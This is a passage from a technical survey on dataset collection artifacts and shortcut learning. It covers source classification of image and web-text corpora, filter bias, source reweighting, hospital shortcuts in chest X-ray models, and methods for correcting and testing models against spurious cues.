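This conclusion depends on DINOv2 and on the clustering, and one of the study's own tests shows a weakness. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with software that adds plausible detail, then tried to tell the enlarged versions from the originals. Both versions show the same things, so features that captured only content would give 50% accuracy, the same as chance. A simple classifier trained on the DINOv2 features scored 76.6%, so the features still contain information about resolution, but clustering the same features did no better than chance, at 50.0%.

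The researchers see this as an advantage, because the clusters didn't reflect an artifact that the features contained. But clustering could miss a difference in content just as easily as one in resolution. It groups images by their largest differences, such as people versus landscapes, and a smaller systematic difference between datasets may not affect the groups at all. Larger versions of DINOv2 and different numbers of clusters gave similarly low scores, but these checks don't address the problem. The method also can't detect differences in content that DINOv2 doesn't represent.

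Other evidence suggests the content does differ considerably. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) converted images from the same three collections into forms that keep only some of the information, and trained a new classifier on each form.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
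| Maps of the type of object in each area | 69.8% |
| Long written descriptions | 66.1% |
| New pictures generated from short descriptions | 58.1% |
| Lists of the objects present | About 52% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

A written description contains no pixels, so it can't carry traces of resizing, although the model that wrote it might mention that a picture looks blurry. The generated pictures all came from the same image generator, so they share a processing history. Both scores are well above the 33.3% expected by chance. YFCC has more outdoor scenes, for instance, while DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds. "Near chance" therefore understates the differences in content, even though size alone is a strong clue to an image's source.

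Traces of image size are a nuisance when comparing what two collections show, but an auditor looking for artifacts wants to find them. A classifier trained to predict which dataset an image came from suits the auditor better than DINOv2, because it will use any difference it can find, whereas DINOv2 was trained to disregard much of what the auditor is looking for. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare supervised tests to a game of whac-a-mole, since a network that can no longer use one superficial clue will use another. This is a drawback when measuring content, but it lets an auditor find one artifact after another.

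Whether such an artifact matters depends on how useful it is for the training task, as well as how detectable it is. If most of the small images in a captioned corpus came from online shops, traces of small size would predict product names in the captions, and a model trained to match images with text could learn that link.

### Telling web corpora apart

Mansour and Heckel applied source classification to text by training a language model with 160 million parameters to distinguish C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, using 160 million tokens from each. All three corpora come from Common Crawl, and their developers removed duplicates and filtered them with broadly similar rules. The classifier still identified the source of 74.8% of documents, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the researchers joined several documents from the same corpus into one text, accuracy rose to 95.2%, so small differences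 add up over a batch of documents.

For some pairs of corpora, knowing how they were built helps narrow down why a classifier can tell them apart. FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, so the two share the same extraction and basic filtering. The classifier told them apart 78.1% of the time, mainly because of the quality filter. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so it can't contain pages about COVID-19, and a classifier could recognise some documents from other corpora by their date alone.

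Mansour and Heckel examined C4 and FineWeb most closely. Two machine-learning researchers studied examples from both and then sorted 100 documents by dataset, with an average accuracy of 63%. The classifier reached 87.4%. To find out what the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel altered the text in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version. For three of the versions, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite every document, with each set of instructions allowing more changes than the last.

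| Version of the text | Accuracy, C4 against FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, same format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten freely | 79.5% |
| Original words, formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten without unnecessary formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Rewording the text while keeping its format lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 4 points, but removing line breaks, list markers and extra spaces lowered it by 15. Format was therefore an important clue, as one would expect from corpora made with different extraction tools. The classifier still did much better than guessing without it, so other differences remained. Vocabulary also differs, since word counts alone gave 63.5% accuracy.

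The version rewritten without unnecessary formatting is harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini changed the words and the layout at once and also shortened the documents. The average length fell from 621 tokens to 489 for FineWeb and from 425 to 371 for C4. The remaining 66.0% accuracy probably largely reflects content, but FineWeb documents were still longer, which may also have helped the classifier.

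### Estimating what a model was trained on

A source classifier can also be applied to text that a model writes. Mansour and Heckel tested three models, one trained on each of RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and had each generate text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the right corpus, almost the same as its 89.8% on original documents. Traces of the corpus weakened but survived when models were later trained as assistants, with accuracy in a comparison of the RefinedWeb and DCLM models falling from 97.4% to 89.1%.

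The researchers then used the classifier to estimate the proportions of a training mixture. They took two models trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, Wikipedia and computer code, generated 2,048 texts from each, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources. The classifier mainly confused C4 with a broader Common Crawl collection that overlaps with it. When the researchers added three sources absent from one model's training data to the classifier's options, it assigned almost no texts to two of them. The third was C4, which it again confused with Common Crawl.

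An auditor can correct for some of this confusion. With two sources A and B, let p be the true share of A, α the rate at which the classifier correctly recognises texts from A, and β the rate at which it mistakes texts from B for A. The share q that it assigns to A is then

q = αp + β(1 − p), so p = (q − β) / (α − β).

If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the classifier assigns 48% of a model's texts to A, the corrected estimate is 0.28 / 0.7 = 40%. The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on generated text as on original text. It becomes unreliable when α and β are close, because a small error in the measured share then causes a large error in the corrected estimate.

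Mansour and Heckel point out that if two corpora contain the same sources in different proportions, many of their documents are interchangeable, so no classifier can reliably identify which corpus those documents came from.

*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) infers which datasets a text classifier was trained on by looking inside the model for accidental associations between keywords and classes.

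### Comparing what a filter keeps with what it removes

An auditor needs samples of both the pages a filter keeps and the pages it removes. Published corpora usually contain only the kept pages, so the auditor often has to rerun the filter on unfiltered text.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) audited unlabelled web text to find out whose writing filters remove. They searched Common Crawl for websites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. From each about page, they extracted the site's topic, its location, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and any occupation the person mentioned. They took another page at random from each website and tested ten filters on these pages, six that judged quality and four that checked whether the text was in English.

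Different pipelines use different cutoffs, so the researchers looked at both ends of each filter's ranking. If a filter treated all occupations alike, about 10% of each occupation's pages would fall in the bottom tenth and 10% in the top tenth. For four classifiers that compare pages with examples of good text, the occupations furthest from this were:

| Good examples | Highest share in the bottom tenth | Highest share in the top tenth |
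|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors, 33% | Correspondents, 38% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors, 31% | Game developers, 43% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilters, 25% | Correspondents, 32% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners, 21% | Prize laureates, 35% |

Quality classifiers favour the topics of the good examples they were trained on. For instance, Wikipedia cites a lot of news, so a classifier trained on the pages Wikipedia cites favours journalists' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower on the quality classifiers, although the relationship was weak.

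A filter made of simple rules, such as limits on repetition and symbols, removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers but only 16% from counsellors. Researchers read pages from heavily filtered topics such as fashion and online shops, and found many lists of product names and pages that had probably consisted mostly of pictures. The layout of such pages leaves little connected text after extraction, which may explain their removal better than the quality of the writing does.

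Region mattered most for the filters that check for English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a website in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this difference, since 29% of the East Asian websites belonged to a low-scoring group about products and equipment. To separate the effects of topic and region, Lucy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each page's score from its topic, region, length, type of owner, and whether its country was mainly English-speaking. Pages from Asia still had the lowest scores on all four English filters.

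The researchers found two explanations in the text. The filters sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained many foreign names, and some pages did contain two languages. A filter that scores the entire page can discard the English part of a bilingual page along with the rest.

These figures cover only websites with an about page, and only pages that had already passed a loose check for English, so they may underestimate how much English text the language filters remove. The researchers also tested each filter separately, but in a real pipeline a page has to pass several in a row, and the disadvantages could add up or overlap.

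### Separating format, vocabulary and content

When a classifier can tell two corpora apart, or kept pages from removed ones, the auditor still has to find out why. A sequence of controls narrows down the cause:

1. Divide one corpus in two at random and train a classifier to tell the halves apart. It should score about 50% on new documents. A higher score means that the test itself is faulty.
2. Train a classifier on the two corpora as they are, which gives a score to compare the later steps with.
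3. Select documents with the same mix of dates, topics, page types and lengths from both corpora. If the score drops, the corpora differ in which pages they contain.
4. Find pages that appear in both corpora and compare the two versions. The original page is the same, so apart from any edits made between crawls, a high score must come from processing.
5. Remove line breaks, list markers and extra spaces. The drop shows how much the classifier depended on visible formatting.
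6. Reduce each document to its word counts. The score now reflects vocabulary, which depends on both subject and style.
7. Have a language model rewrite or summarise every document in a uniform style. What remains is mostly content.

Each step needs a newly trained classifier, since an old one might fail simply because the altered text differs from its training data. The steps also don't split the score into a separate contribution from each clue. If layout and vocabulary each identified the corpus perfectly, removing either one would leave the score unchanged, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing each clue on its own, as well as removing it, helps avoid this mistake.

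Extraction tools leave some artifacts that remain after formatting is removed, such as stray colons and unanswered forum questions. Rewriting may hide the colons but can't restore the missing text, so a processing fault can look like a difference in content. Only comparing the same pages in both corpora would expose the fault.

### Conclusions that need a training run

Counting and source classification can show that a trace exists, that a model could detect it, and which pages a filter removes. An auditor can find out whether language models pick up the trace by examining text from an existing model whose training data is known. Finding out whether the trace affects performance requires training models on data with and without it.

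Mansour and Heckel trained small models on each of seven corpora and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on C4 and 54.8 on DCLM, while one trained on DCLM had 32.3 on DCLM and 41.2 on C4. Training on an equal mixture of all seven corpora gave 32.8 on C4 and 33.4 on DCLM, close to the models trained on each corpus alone. The differences between the corpora therefore affect what a model predicts well. But the corpora differ in format, vocabulary and content at once, so these runs can't isolate the difference responsible, which would require training models on the same pages processed in different ways.

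Training runs are also necessary to decide whether a change in the mix of pages is good or bad, because topic counts don't measure a mixture's effect on the model. The WebOrganizer paper trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on mixtures of formats, then predicted which mixtures would suit two benchmarks. The predicted best mixture for MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, contained much more science and technology. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it contained more about homes, hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials.

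In one comparison of quality filters with random selection, randomly chosen pages that matched the filter's mix of topics and formats produced 84% of the average gain in benchmark scores from FineWeb-Edu's filter, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. To understand DCLM's filter, an auditor therefore has to compare pages within the same topic and format.

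## Preventing and removing collection artifacts

A team has the most control over artifacts before it collects anything, when it can still choose its sources. Later fixes discard examples or information, and most work only if someone has already identified the artifact.

### Planning the collection

The most reliable protection is to draw every class from every source in the same proportions. If each hospital supplies one X-ray with pneumonia for every four without, a network can still recognise the hospital, but this no longer helps it predict the diagnosis. If a hospital's departments use different scanners, the proportions also have to match across departments.

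Collectors can balance a dataset only on attributes they have recorded, so they should record the source of each example and, where possible, the device, the department or photographer, the date, and the query used to find it.

Dataset builders should also choose a file format in advance, ask every source for original files, and convert them all with the same script. Detail lost when a source compresses a photograph can't be restored, so matching formats afterwards means degrading the other class too, as with the generated images in GenImage. For the same reason, they should run all text through a single extractor, including the good and bad examples used to train a quality classifier.

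Teams often cannot collect equal proportions, for instance because a specialist hospital sees far more patients with a disease than a general one. They can then try to restore the balance by weighting.

### Reweighting by source

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and the disease is present in 40% of those from A and 10% of those from B. To make source and label independent, each example gets the weight

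w(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y),

which is the number of such examples expected under independence divided by the actual number.

| | X-rays | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, disease | 400 | 250 | 0.625 |
| A, no disease | 600 | 750 | 1.25 |
| B, disease | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |
| B, no disease | 900 | 750 | 0.833 |

After weighting, the disease rate is 25% at both hospitals. The price is less precision, because training now depends heavily on the 100 patients with the disease at B. The effective sample size,

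n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. It is 1,707 for the whole dataset of 2,000, but only 320 for the 500 patients with the disease. If B had supplied just 10 of those 500 patients, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective number would be 39.

If B had supplied no patients with the disease, no weight could bring their total to 250, and the dataset would contain no example of the disease on B's scanners. The team could still train on A alone, unless A had supplied only patients with the disease, as in the COVID-19 datasets that took each class from a separate source.

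Undersampling is a simpler way to balance the sources. The team could keep all 500 patients with the disease and discard X-rays of healthy patients from B until the disease rate there is also 40%, but this would leave only 150 of B's 900 healthy patients.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding an unbalanced source is safer than leaving it out. They used four public chest X-ray collections, treating each as one hospital. For nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on the same data plus data from a second hospital. They tested both networks on both hospitals and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

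Adding X-rays from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43.5%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of X-rays constant, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

To find out whether the networks had learned to recognise the hospital, they compared patients for whom this shortcut gives the right answer (ill patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and healthy patients at the other) with the rest. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second, as one would expect from a network that uses the shortcut.

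Part of the harm may have a different cause. Worst-group accuracy was low throughout, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, probably because networks that train on few cases seldom predict the disease. Adding a hospital with even fewer cases could make them predict it less often, even if they don't recognize the hospital. This would fit the finding that adding a hospital usually did more harm the lower its disease rate was compared with the original hospital's.

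Compton and colleagues then balanced the disease rates by undersampling. In 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, the balanced data from both hospitals gave better results than the unbalanced data, but it also beat the single hospital's data in only 33. Balancing lowered the score in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded useful X-rays. The researchers did not test reweighting, which would have kept them.

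A team that receives data from a second hospital should train the model with and without that data and compare the results for each group, because the combined average would not reveal a problem within one group.

### Re-encoding, cropping and masking

If the sources can't be balanced, the team can try to make the artifact harder for the model to detect, but each method also removes information the model might need.

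| Step | Removes | Also destroys | Can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every image at the same JPEG quality | Differences in file format | Fine detail | Traces of earlier compression |
| Crop to the centre | Corner tags, letters, borders | Anything relevant near the edge | Noise and contrast throughout the image |
| Mask the background | Scenery, rulers, other objects | Informative context | Lighting on the object, the outline of the mask |

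Cropping does little to remove scanner differences. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital from smaller and smaller crops of the centre of an X-ray. With a crop of 8 by 8 pixels, 64 of the original 50,176, accuracy was still 73%, compared with 25% for guessing, so any crop that keeps enough of the lungs for a diagnosis would also reveal the hospital.

Masking depends on how well software can separate the object from its surroundings. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the background instead of blacking it out. In a test with four types of vehicle in four settings, most standard correction methods failed almost completely, while background swapping did well. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to imperfect separation. If the software separates one class more cleanly than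 another, the ragged edges become a new artifact.

If an artifact is easy to imitate, adding it to random training examples can work better than removing it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted watermarks onto random ImageNet pictures, so that a watermark no longer indicated any class, and retrained a network's last layer on them. This reduced the accuracy lost when the test pictures were watermarked from 25.4 percentage points to 5.8.

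### Correcting a model that has learned an artifact

Further training on clean data may not stop a network from relying on an artifact. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) trained a network on chest X-rays marked with a different symbol for each of five diagnoses, and then on roughly 2,200 unmarked X-rays. Its average AUC was 0.814 on unmarked test images but 0.012 when each symbol appeared only on X-rays without the matching diagnosis, which shows that its predictions still followed the symbols almost perfectly. Training on unmarked X-rays does not penalise reliance on the symbols, so to unlearn the link, a network needs examples in which the artifact appears without the label it was associated with.

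A network of the same design that had first learned to match X-rays with radiologists' reports reached 0.648 in the same test. It also relied on the symbols, but much less.

Many correction methods start by dividing the data into groups, each with one label and one value of the artifact, such as "cancer, hospital A". Delzer and Bender compared five methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group.
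- Group DRO gives more weight during training to whichever groups have the highest error.
- P-ClArC estimates the direction v in the network's internal features that corresponds to the artifact, then replaces each example's features a with a − v vᵀ(a − z), where v has length 1 and z is the average for examples without the artifact. All examples then look artifact-free along that direction.
- RR-ClArC leaves the features alone but penalises the network if its output changes along v.
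- CFKD generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using small datasets in which the artifact almost always matched the label. Most datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the match held for 98% of the images in one or both classes. The smallest groups had eight training and two validation images. One uncorrected network scored 99% on tissue images in validation but averaged 55.3% across the four groups in the test.

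The table gives this average group accuracy for six of the nine dataset versions. Methods that need group labels received correct ones. In the first four rows, the artifact is tied to both classes.

| Task (misleading feature) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
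| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital, one class only) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions, but it had an advantage because its teacher network, trained on balanced data, judged four altered versions of every image. Bender is also the lead developer of CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it usually had only 32 images to retrain on, and the network had already memorised most of them.

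Only the watermark and the hospital are clearly collection artifacts, and the results for the hospital are mixed. When the hospital was tied to just one class, CFKD and RR-ClArC produced no gain, while the simpler methods gained about six points. Delzer and Bender could not explain CFKD's failure, partly because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic requires a specialist.

### Where the group labels come from

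All these methods except CFKD require a record of which examples have the artifact, and real datasets rarely include one. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with groups inferred by SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They obtained usable groups for only five of the nine dataset versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew most of the boundaries by hand, already knowing which artifact they were looking for. On the tissue images, SpRAy sometimes separated images with a black bar from the rest instead of separating the two hospitals.

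In the smiling task, SpRAy assigned 30 pictures of people who weren't smiling to one of the small groups, but only six belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%.

Even with correct labels, it was still difficult to choose among many versions of a corrected model. When a group has only two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model can easily look perfect by luck. The follicle images had larger groups, but the team's selection rule still picked a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% when another would have scored 81.1%. Methods with few settings to tune, such as Group DRO, were less affected.

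An artifact is easier to remove when a team can produce it at will, because the team can then measure how strongly each of a network's internal features responds to it. Bykov and colleagues did this by adding Chinese characters to pictures. They could discard up to 10% of the network's features, starting with those most sensitive to the characters, without a significant loss of accuracy on a new task.

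### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

A dataset with one artifact often has several. To study this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset for training networks to distinguish city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and a city or country object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training pictures. According to *GRIT* (2025), a method for learning from pairs of pictures, only 10 of the 4,000 training pictures in each class have two cues that don't match the car.

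They applied Group DRO with labels for each cue alone and for both together. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the cues were misleading.

| Cues labelled | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a wrong object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a wrong background. Across four methods, the loss from the unlabelled cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Methods that guess the groups from a network's early mistakes had similar trouble. The network learned the background first and the object slightly later, so its mistakes at any one time mainly revealed only one of the two cues.

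The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks less dependent on texture, but the boost that a watermark gave to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. The test set has 50 pictures of cartons, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

On UrbanCars, every method with labels for just one of the two cues still did better than standard training when both cues were wrong. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why with a simple linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct label. Suppose the car itself contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2. With a wrong background and a helpful object, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the prediction is correct. If training removes the object's influence, the total falls to −1 and the prediction is wrong, because the object no longer offsets the background.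 But when both cues are wrong, removing the object's influence raises the total from −3 to −1.

In this model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst group, though it can lower accuracy in other groups. A team doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the real evidence outweighs those that remain. Alavi also found the predicted pattern in deep networks, but proved it only for the linear model.

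Removing several shortcuts at once works better. Li and colleagues edited the training pictures to vary each cue, trained a separate last layer for each kind of edit, and combined the layers' predictions according to which kind of edit a test picture most resembled. The accuracy loss when both cues were wrong shrank to 5.9 points. This method requires knowing both cues in advance, which later methods try to avoid. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 28.4% with standard training and 75.2% with Group DRO and full group labels. Without group labels, *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 71.6%, and *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0%.

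Automatic editing can make a label wrong if the software changes the car while replacing the background. In one of Alavi's simulations, where the remaining shortcuts predicted the label perfectly, one such mistake among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero. Limiting the size of the model's weights made it less sensitive to such mistakes, but people should still check a sample of the edits.

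### Testing on sources the model has never seen

A corrected model may still rely on an artifact that nobody has identified. A source-held-out test can reveal this without anyone naming the artifact, because its examples come from sources that contributed nothing to training. To design one, a team should:

1. Set aside entire sources before developing the model, and check that no patient, photographer or duplicate image appears on both sides.
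2. Choose sources that contain every class and differ from the training sources in equipment and procedures. A hospital with the same scanners can't show whether a model depends on them.
3. Report accuracy for each class at each source. Pooling the sources would again reward a model for telling them apart.

Testing on one held-out source can reveal a failure, but not how much performance varies between sources. If a model fails at one in five hospitals, a test on k randomly chosen hospitals has a 1 − 0.8ᵏ chance of including at least one where it fails. That chance is 20% for one hospital, 67% for five and 89% for ten, and it takes 14 hospitals to exceed 95%. Adding patients from the same hospitals doesn't raise this chance, although each hospital needs enough patients for a failure to be recognisable.

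Few teams can hold out 14 hospitals for testing. A team with data from five can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital has been the test set. Each time, the team has to make every choice about the model again, using only data from the four training hospitals.

The test loses its value if the team uses it to choose a model. Suppose a team tests 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 200 X-rays from a new hospital. If their errors are unrelated, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best will typically score about 85%. A larger test would reduce this exaggeration, but choosing the top scorer also favours models whose shortcuts happen to work at that hospital, so its score there is a poor guide to its accuracy at the next one. Likewise, Alavi's mathematical guarantee for corrected models holds only if the data behind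 it played no part in choosing the model or the edits.

A team needs separate data sources for training, choosing between models and final testing. If the team changes the model because of a poor final test result, it needs a different source to test the new version, because the original test source has become part of development.
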